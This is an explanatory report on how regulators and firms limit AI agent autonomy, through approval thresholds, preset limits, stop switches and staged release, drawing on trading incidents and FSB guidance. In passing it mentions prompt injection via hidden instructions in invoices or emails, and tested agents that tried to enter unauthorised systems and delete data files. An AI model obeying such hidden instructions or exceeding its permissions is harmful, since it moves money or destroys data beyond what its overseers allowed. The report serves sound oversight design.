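# Which sectors restrict AI agent autonomy, and on what criteria

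## AI agents and the ways a rule can limit them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change something outside the system. Regulators limit what agents may do without a person involved, but their limits and reasons differ. This report covers finance, healthcare, government services and critical infrastructure such as power and water. It leaves out vehicles, aircraft and weapons because they have their own regulatory regimes.

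Suppose a supplier bills a company £4,800, and the company has to check the bill and pay it. A chatbot can read the bill and tell an accounts clerk that the total doesn't match the order, but the clerk has to do the rest. Fixed automation can pay the bill, but only by following steps a programmer set in advance. For example, a script might take the figure from the box at the bottom right, compare it with the purchase order, and pay if the two match. If the supplier moves the box, the script fails. An AI agent is given a goal and a set of tools, and works out the steps as it runs. It might find that the delivery was two crates short, search the mailbox for an explanation, write to the supplier, and pay the smaller sum by bank transfer.

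Agents differ from fixed automation by degree. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places systems on a continuum, according to how much of a task the software decides at run time and how much a designer fixed in advance. Most of the corporate deployments in that study were fixed workflows with some adaptive steps. For a regulator, the difference between an agent and a chatbot matters more. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. An agent that misreads an invoice, for example, can send the wrong payment to the bank without a clerk seeing it first, unless a rule or a designer requires someone to check.

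There is no standard definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI stresses the independent completion of a task for the user, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. The choice of definition can decide what a rule covers. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme, counts only systems that are built on large language models and are allowed to act without approval of each step. If a law borrowed that definition, it would not apply to a system whose every step a clerk had to approve. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, uses a broader definition that includes agents built on any kind of algorithm. The EU AI Act, which restricts AI by listed use, has no legal category of "agent", but according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*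 (2026), agents meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

How much damage the invoice agent could do depends on its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy is how much it may do before a person must act or approve. Reach is which systems it can get into, and whether it can change them or only read them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls reach "action-space" in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar distinction with the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can call only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and almost no reach. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can make an agent with the same model and tools ask before every action or before none. If that is right,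 a regulator can demand less autonomy without demanding a weaker model.

### Five ways to limit an agent

The bluntest limit is a ban, which could forbid agents to send money at all or reserve one decision for people, such as whether to pay a disputed bill. The invoice agent could still read, check and draft. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), on the design of agents for regulated settings, describes low autonomy in high-stakes work as often deliberate, because it keeps checkpoints and human authority in place. A ban requires no evidence about how well the agent performs, which is an advantage while no such evidence exists, but it also rules out work the agent would have done well.

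Under prior approval, a person must agree before the action takes effect. For example, an agent prepares a payment, a clerk checks the supplier, the sum and the reason, and the payment goes through only if the clerk approves it. A rule can require this for every payment or only for those above, say, £1,000.

Prior approval depends on a clerk who reads what is on the screen, but people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. IMDA adds that the tendency is stronger when the system has performed reliably in the past, so approval may become a weaker check as the agent improves. If one prepared payment in 500 is wrong, a clerk who reviews 100 a day sees, on average, one bad payment and 499 good ones in a five-day week. DRCF describes a related problem, "consent fatigue", in which users tire of reading requests and start to agree automatically.

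IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take to review them. Few rejections and quick reviews may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without properly checking them, or that the agent is nearly always right, and organisations can't tell which from these figures alone.

Under supervision, the invoice agent pays without prior approval while a person watches and can step in, usually with a stop switch that halts the software or withdraws its permissions at once. The agent may act too quickly for the person to intervene. DRCF notes that an agent could compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously. A transfer that has left the bank may be hard to get back. Supervising payments therefore requires a built-in delay, because the stop switch can only prevent payments that haven't gone out yet. For example,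 if the agent queues its transfers for release at five o'clock, the supervisor has the afternoon to review them.

Other software or hardware enforces a preset limit, so the agent cannot exceed it even when nobody is watching. For example, the bank's system might refuse any transfer from the agent above £5,000, or to an account that isn't on an approved list. Writing "never pay more than £5,000" into the agent's instructions is much weaker, because it relies on the model to comply. IMDA recommends controls in the system itself for this reason. Its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, warns that safeguards written into prompts may be bypassed or "forgotten".

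Terminal 3, one of the companies in Singapore's framework, has built a system close to the invoice case, in which an agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. The agent never receives the salary figures or bank details.

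A preset limit restricts only what its designer chose to measure. For example, a ceiling of £5,000 per payment would let an agent pay fifty false invoices of £4,900 each, or £245,000 in all. An additional daily limit on total payments would block most of that.

The last way is to release the agent in stages, giving it more autonomy or reach as evidence builds up. The invoice agent might spend its first three months drafting payments for a clerk to make. If its drafts prove accurate, it might pay bills under £200 from long-standing suppliers, and larger ones later. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own developers, on systems with lower levels of data access, and blocked connections to external tool servers. During that phase it built central logging and tested its safeguards against attack. It then began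 to extend access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

### Three questions, and how much force a rule has

Most real rules mix these five methods, and they can be compared by asking the same three questions about each rule. The first question is what test, or risk criterion, decides how strictly the rule limits a use. A rule based on transaction value treats a £50 bill and a £50,000 bill differently, while one based on reversibility treats them alike if neither payment can be recalled.

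A rule can also require a person to act before each payment, before some payments, while the agent is running, or only afterwards in an audit.

Finally, a rule can set an evidence standard, which specifies what someone must show, and to whom, before the agent may run with less human involvement. This requirement matters in practice because developers publish little safety information. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in.

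How binding the answers are also depends on the kind of document they come from. Laws are binding, and breaking them has consequences. For example, UK consumer law applies whether a person or an AI agent deals with the customer, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains.

An authority can issue guidance on how it expects firms to meet their duties, or on what it regards as good practice. The same UK authority has told businesses to have people regularly review how their agents perform. Such guidance is not law, but the law behind it still applies, and a firm that ignores its own supervisor's guidance takes an obvious risk. International guidance is further removed from enforcement. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the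 Financial Stability Board, offers a "menu" of 12 practices. The Board coordinates national financial authorities, but its decisions create no legal obligations, and local law continues to apply.

A discussion paper binds nobody. Regulators publish one to collect reactions, and they may never turn it into a rule.

### The UK's five levels of autonomy

The forum's members are the UK regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. They state that the forum's discussion paper of 31 March 2026 doesn't indicate current or future policy, but its five-level scale is useful as a vocabulary. The right-hand column below applies the scale to invoices.

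| Level | What the system does | The invoice software at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to a request in the moment and takes no outside action | Extracts the total from a bill |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps with approved tools and leaves execution to the user | Compares the bill with the order and proposes a payment |
| Operator | Handles a bounded workflow from start to finish once a user authorises it | Pays a batch of bills and reports back |
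| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Agrees new payment dates with suppliers and asks before large transfers |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Runs all the company's payments within a budget |

The term "operator" has different meanings in the British DRCF's work and in the paper it cites for the idea of levels. DRCF uses it for software that runs a whole workflow. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), so their "operator" is a person who directs everything, at the lowest level of agent autonomy.

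A more serious difficulty is that the UK scale measures autonomy and sophistication together, so memory, coordination and self-improvement all raise a system's level. A highly capable agent that must ask before every payment might count as a collaborator based on its abilities but as an assistant based on its permissions. A regulator who wanted to limit autonomy alone would need to separate the two, as Feng and colleagues do.

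The paper's description of the market also soon became outdated. In March, DRCF put most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and called collaborators mostly theoretical. By May, IMDA was describing a company, Stability Solutions, with 26 agents that look much like the fourth level. They run around the clock across almost all the company's functions, write code, and monitor and resolve network problems.

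*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this sort to an early ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that anchors regulation. A level can carry legal consequences. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, according to the think tank interface, liability moves from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. An agent's level on the DRCF scale has no comparable consequence. The regulators want clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval, and suggest that one could be the moment it needs payment details, but they set no figure or evidence standard.

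### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework comes closer to answering the three questions. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 and issued version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

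IMDA's risk criterion combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. IMDA judges severity by the field of use, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo what it does. It judges likelihood by the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted material. The invoice agent is high-risk on several of these factors because it moves money, its payments may be irreversible, and it reads documents from strangers, which might contain hidden instructions.

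The framework describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action; approves significant steps and can take over at any time; approves only critical steps; or only observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards. Payments appear at more than one degree. IMDA lists "making payments" among the irreversible actions that may call for approval, and elsewhere gives payments "above a predefined amount" as the example of a critical step. A company could therefore cite the framework whether it had a clerk approve every invoice or only the large ones, and it would have to set the amount itself.

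Dayos, a business software company, set limits on its AI agent by scoring each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent isn't allowed to handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. The scheme is sensible, but the case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees and no error rate, so it can't show whether Dayos chose the right limits.

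The evidence standard is the least developed part of the framework. IMDA recommends that organisations test whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, asks for approval when it should, calls the right tools and copes with errors. It also recommends repeating the tests in realistic conditions, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. For the invoice agent, that would mean running the same difficult invoices through it many times, including some with hidden instructions. The framework sets no pass mark, and the organisation that wants to deploy the agent also judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

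## Automated trading: preset limits and stop switches

Trading software was acting without a person's approval long before agents built on language models existed. Securities regulators in the US and the EU require preset limits that apply before orders reach the exchange, and people to monitor the orders that get through. They don't require prior approval of each order, because a program can send thousands in the time a person needs to read one. The US and EU rules are both legally binding.

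### What the US and EU rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires risk management controls at brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, whether they trade with their own money or pass on customers' orders.

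Before an order leaves, the broker's controls must compare the running total with credit or capital limits that the broker set in advance for the customer and for the whole firm. They must also stop orders whose price or size is out of range and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC requires "appropriate" limits but gives no figures, so each broker sets its own.

The broker must also keep control of the limits, so a hedge fund trading through a bank's connection can't raise its own. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* summarises a narrow exception for checks on regulatory compliance. A broker may hand some of these checks to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive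 must certify that they comply with the rule.

The EU's version is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, is a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Before releasing an algorithm, a firm must test it away from live markets to make sure that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working under stress. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange. Someone appointed by senior management must then authorise the launch. The firm has to limit how many instruments the algorithm may trade, how many exchanges it may use, what orders it may place and how large a position it may take. According to the preamble, firms should set cautious limits and monitor the algorithm more closely at launch, which is close to releasing an agent in stages.

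Once the algorithm is live, RTS 6 requires automatic checks on the price, value and volume of every order, and on the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle shuts the system off after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and only a designated employee can turn it back on. A firm may send an order that its own limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. This is the only case in which RTS 6 requires a person to approve an individual order.

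The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm also needs a stop switch, or "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. Every year the risk managers write a validation report, which senior management must approve. The firm tests its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

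Neither rule requires a firm to get a regulator's approval before an algorithm goes live. The firm gathers and judges the evidence itself, and the regulator may examine the records later, as happened at Knight Capital after the firm's losses.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software took 45 minutes to build up positions that cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

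Knight had written code to take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code had to be installed on all eight servers of Knight's order router, which splits each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

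The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on, so the signal that started the new program on seven servers started the old one on the eighth. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg after the change. Without the counter, the server kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

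Only 212 parent orders reached the faulty code. The router turned them into millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped the router, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

Knight's staff had several chances to step in. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code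 from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

Knight lacked two controls that the Market Access Rule requires. It had no adequate check at the router's exit, such as comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, and no firm-wide capital limit that would block orders automatically. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so a connected limit would have tripped almost at once.

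Knight had assessed itself against the rule the year before and concluded that it complied. Its reviewers had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Relying on self-assessment is a serious weakness in an evidence standard, because a firm can miss the same risk in its review that it missed in its design. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

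### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup accident began with a typing error that the trader then approved twice. The trader, who worked for the bank's London-based securities firm, wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. A data feed was down, so one field on the screen used a price of minus one and showed a value of -58,000,000. The trader checked only that field and saw the figure they expected.

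A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, counts 65 of the 711 as "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override. The rest were "soft blocks", which a trader can dismiss, and the trader dismissed them all without reading through the list. A second box gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

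The FCA traced what happened to the orders:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

Because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, the trader had time to spot a strange risk figure and cancel the basket 14 minutes after entering it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

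The monitoring teams played no part in stopping the order. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it escalated none of 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

One of the soft blocks applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, which was low enough to catch the error. It triggered, but it couldn't display the basket's value because of the missing data feed, and the trader could dismiss it anyway. The trader couldn't dismiss the hard blocks, but they applied to each stock separately, with a ceiling of $2 billion per order, so they didn't limit the basket's total value. The invoice agent's ceiling on each payment left the same gap. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013,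 and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident.

Even so, New York's ceiling was $4 billion, and London adopted the same figure after the accident. That is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken basket of $1 billion could still pass. Firms have a reason to set hard limits high, because low ones also block legitimate large orders. A high limit can still prevent a disaster, but catching smaller mistakes depends on warnings and attentive people.

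Limits also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price moved 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, has since distinguished more firmly between hard and soft blocks. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance on applying the binding rules, treats hard blocks as mandatory under RTS 6 and soft blocks as strongly recommended. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trading desk can override it, and traders shouldn't be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order. For soft blocks, it recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, before they can proceed. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against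 the parent order, to prevent loops like Knight's.

According to ESMA, the limits on algorithmic trading apply when an algorithm chooses an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a trader approves every order. The Citigroup trader's two approvals are a good argument for this position.

### What carries over to AI agents

Preset limits are useful because they act as fast as the software they control. When software acts faster than people can read, requiring their approval either slows it to their pace or leads them to approve orders without checking them. Knight's staff were watching and still couldn't work out what was happening in time. A preset limit also works without anyone identifying what went wrong. A $4 billion ceiling stops a $444 billion order whether the cause is old code, a typing error or a language model that misread its instructions.

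According to ESMA, some trading firms already use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but preset limits apply to these orders as they do to any others. ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of AI-generated signals when they design their limits. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

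Trading orders are unusually easy to limit because each consists of a few fields, such as the instrument, price and quantity, that a computer can check against preset values. Preset limits are harder to apply to an agent with a mailbox and a web browser, which can do things that nobody has listed. A company could cap the agent at 50 emails a day, but a single email might promise a customer a refund the company doesn't owe, and no numerical limit can distinguish that email from a harmless one. Preset limits therefore suit payments, deletions and repeated actions much better than actions whose harm lies in their wording.

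For those other actions, a firm can list the few things the agent may do and block everything else. This is stricter than the trading rules, which mostly stop orders that break a limit and let the rest through.

Some of the other trading controls transfer more easily to AI agents. A throttle that shuts a system down after too many repeats requires no analysis of what the system is doing, and any firm can record which agent took which action. Testing is harder to transfer because an agent that moves between several tools may take a different route on every run. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them, and such an agent needs the same end-to-end testing.

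US securities regulators have so far only made suggestions about AI agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the brokerage industry's own regulator, overseen by the SEC. Its December 2025 oversight report warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. The report's section on generative AI, *GenAI*, suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them, but gave no threshold or test. A later FINRA blog post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, added that agents may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes. By then, firms were looking at agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

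FINRA's next report, published in December 2026, is more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The FINRA report's suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A firm that followed the last suggestion would keep its agents out of trading, even though the Market Access Rule already imposes limits there. This caution makes some sense because FINRA is worried about agents that go beyond their task and compound their own errors, and an agent could do both while keeping each order within the limits.

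Retail brokers are moving toward more autonomy for AI agents. In mid-2026, after Robinhood introduced AI trading tools, lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of trading by agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view, and Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* lists investor protection first among their concerns. The Market Access Rule does little to protect investors, because its financial limits protect the broker and the market. An agent could put a customer's entire savings into one bad stock without breaching those limits.

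## AI agents in banking and payments: approval above a threshold

Trading rules mostly don't require prior approval because orders are placed too fast for a person to approve them. A bank or insurer makes far fewer large payments than a trading program places orders, so a person can approve the large ones while software handles the rest. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommends this kind of control for AI agents that move money. It published draft guidance on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Neither version is binding, and the FSB lets each institution decide which payments need approval.

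Banks were still deciding how far to trust agents when the guidance came out. The FSB's draft described them as cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing work. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes JPMorgan's plans for 2026, which included agents that could run by themselves for hours. Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, said longer-running agents weren't ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

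### How much oversight a use needs

The FSB sets out its risk criterion in Sound Practice 10, the part of its draft guidance on human oversight. It asks institutions to match their oversight of each use of AI to that use's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Materiality is roughly how much the use matters to the institution, and explainability is how well people can understand how the system reached its output.

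An agent's materiality and risk can differ greatly. Sorting a bank's incoming mail is minor work, but an agent that does it is dangerous if it can also reach the payment system, because a stranger might get it to send money by emailing it instructions. The FSB doesn't explain how to weigh the five factors, so two banks could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions.

The draft lists six common forms of oversight, which an institution can combine:

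| FSB's term | What people do | FSB's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Oversee a system with help from other AI | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer is frustrated |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits | Overseeing AI agents |
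| Kill switch | Halt a system, or move its work back to people in stages | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against a system's output | Reviewing a refused loan |

Only human-in-the-loop oversight guarantees that a person sees a payment before it goes out. The FSB suggests it for work where accuracy matters more than speed, as it does for most large payments. But the FSB associates agents with human-in-command oversight, where people set the limits and the agent handles individual cases. With that oversight alone, an agent could pay the wrong company without anyone looking at the payment.

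Forms of oversight other than prior approval are weak protection once money has moved. An appeal can reverse a refused loan, but it can't recover a transfer after a fraudster has emptied the receiving account. EU law requires banks to deliver instant euro transfers within ten seconds, which leaves a supervisor almost no time to use a stop switch.

The draft therefore adds more specific controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially where customers' money is involved. An institution can require human approval, or authorisation by two people, "above a certain value". It can also keep an audit trail of what the agent did and restrict the agent's direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment.

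### One treasury payment

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent in its treasury, the department that manages its cash. The agent receives a request to pay £3 million to a reinsurer, a company that covers part of the insurer's own risk. If the insurer followed the FSB's draft closely, the payment might go as follows.

The agent has its own identifier, so the insurer's records show which agent handled the request. It also has only the permissions it needs for the job (least privilege). It can read the reinsurance contract and the ledger and prepare a payment, but it can't send one.

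The insurer's threshold for dual authorisation is £1 million, so two employees must authorise this payment. One compares the reinsurer's account number with the one recorded when the contract began. The other checks that £3 million is due. A third employee then releases the money through the payment system.

The insurer's software records the data and tools the agent used, its reasoning at each decision, and the result it counted as success. The FSB wants institutions to check these records for signs that an agent is exceeding its task. For example, the insurer should ask why if the treasury agent opened customer files to prepare a payment to a reinsurer.

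If a fraudster sent the request and changed the account number, an employee who checked the number against the file would catch it. But if both employees rely only on the agent's summary, and it wrongly lists the details as matching, they are not much safer than the Citigroup trader who approved the same wrong order twice. Dual authorisation works best when the approvers consult records that the agent didn't write and can't change.

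A fraudster who asked for £30,000 would avoid both approvals, because the request falls below the insurer's threshold. Under the restriction on access, an employee would still have to release the payment to the bank, but might do so in a batch of several hundred. The FSB offers these controls as examples of steps that institutions take, so the insurer could also let the agent send small payments directly, in which case nobody would see the £30,000 leave.

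### Choosing the threshold

The FSB does not specify an amount for the threshold, although the amount largely determines what the threshold achieves. A single global figure would make little sense, because £10,000 is a large payment for a small credit union and a trivial one for an international bank.

An agent might prepare 400 payments a day, 380 of them for about £2,000 and 20 for about £200,000. With an approval threshold of £10,000, people review only the 20 larger payments, which make up 5% of the payments but 84% of the money. At three minutes each, the reviews take an hour. The agent can still send about £760,000 a day without approval.

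A threshold of £1,000 would require review of every transaction, which would take 20 hours a day, or nearly three people's full-time work. The reviewers would also be prone to automation bias and consent fatigue. A threshold of £1 million would trigger no reviews on an ordinary day.

An institution could set an agent's payment limits by working back from the loss it can bear. If it could absorb £100,000 of bad payments in a day, it would need a cap on the agent's daily total as well as a threshold for each payment. The FSB's draft does not include this calculation or require an institution to show a supervisor how it arrived at its figure. Firms that set their own figure may set it too high, as Citigroup's $4 billion ceiling suggests.

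Transaction value is also a poor guide to some risks. DIGIT's final report, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), includes a case study of a large life insurer that tested its AI agents before using them. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Deleting a file has no transaction value, so a payment threshold would not have sent it to a person for approval.

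Some payments should require approval whatever their size. A first payment to a new supplier is riskier than a repeat payment to an established one, and a payment to an account number that has just changed is riskier still. The draft allows for this by recommending that institutions set not only a value threshold but also a list of actions an agent may never take and a list of actions that need approval, including high-risk actions and steps outside the task a person originally gave it.

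### Checking the people who approve

The draft describes oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is the hardest of these for a payments team, because holding up a correct payment annoys a colleague and a supplier, while a clerk who approves a bad one can point out that the agent recommended it. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of a reviewer's decisions, which a bank fails to do if it judges clerks by the number of payments they clear.

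The FSB also wants institutions to investigate reviewers who approve everything without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping, and reviewers who override an agent so often that the agent may be at fault. Approval figures alone can't distinguish a careless reviewer from an excellent agent, and the same is true of the rejection rates that Singapore's IMDA recommends tracking. An institution could test reviewers by adding a few deliberately wrong payments to the queue, with a block on their release, and counting how many each reviewer stops. Airport security has long tested baggage screeners in much the same way, using false images of weapons.

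Another recommendation is to have staff who took no part in designing the agent monitor it after launch. This addresses part of what went wrong at Knight Capital, where neither the designers nor the firm's review of its own controls identified the risk. These staff still work for the institution, though, and may be reluctant to stop a project that senior managers have announced.

As the number of agents grows, people may not be able to monitor them all. The FSB accepts that AI may have to do most of the monitoring in some cases, while the institution and named individuals remain accountable. AI monitoring could work well for spotting an unusual payee among thousands of payments. It is less convincing if the monitor and the agent run on the same model, because both might misread an invoice in the same way. The FSB is similarly concerned that reliance on a few shared models could lead many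 financial institutions to act the same way at once.

### The evidence an institution needs

The draft sets a weak standard of evidence. It recommends limiting an agent's contact with outside systems until the institution is "confident" that the agent can deal with those systems safely. It also recommends testing agents by trying to make them break their limits, and by observing how they behave with other agents before and after launch. But the FSB sets no pass mark, and the institution that wants to use the agent decides when it is confident enough.

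Institutions should also define what would move an agent from one form of oversight to another, such as a change in its measured performance. For example, an institution might raise an agent's approval threshold from £10,000 to £20,000 after six months without a wrong payment, and lower it again after any serious error. This would be a sensible way to release an agent in stages, but it would require a fair amount of data. If one payment in 10,000 is badly wrong, an agent that makes 400 payments a day will make such an error about once every 25 working days, so a first week without one is little evidence that the agent is reliable.

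### What the final version changed

After the consultation closed in July, the FSB made its advice on agents stricter. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes three changes. The FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight where the risk is higher, and it wants institutions to set clear risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

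The triggers matter most for payments. The draft already contained approval thresholds and checkpoints, but only as items in a long list of possible steps. An institution can program a clear trigger into its payment software, and an auditor can test it. For example, software can enforce "Ask a person before paying any account we haven't paid before", but not an instruction as vague as "Apply appropriate oversight".

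Comparing agents with employees had some appeal because companies already know how to give new staff a login, a spending limit and a manager, and how to withdraw them when someone leaves. But controls on staff also depend on judgement and consequences. An employee who may spend £10,000 at a time would probably ask someone before making forty such payments in a minute, if only to avoid being sacked. An agent might make all forty because each was within its authority. In its new wording, the FSB warns institutions that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

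According to the same report, the FSB attributed the stricter text to the responses to its consultation, growing interest in agents among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

### Responses to the draft

The responses differed. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms, thanked the FSB for its leadership. JPMorganChase said it was strongly aligned with the FSB's approach.

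Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thought the draft was clear but required too little. Its main complaint was that the firms choosing from the "menu" have a commercial reason to move fast, so the guidance might amount to approval of whatever they were already doing. In its experience, firms follow voluntary principles only about as far as they had already planned to.

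In response, the FSB strengthened the content of its final practices but kept them voluntary. DIGIT reports that institutions can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk. The revisions also cover documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The changes only partly address Better Markets' concerns, because a bank can set a clear trigger at an amount too high to be useful.

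National supervisors could close that gap without a worldwide figure by requiring each institution to write down its triggers, justify them with its own payment data and report how much money its agents can move without approval. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), an analysis of the draft, the law firm Skadden expected the practices to influence supervisors even though they create no new standard.

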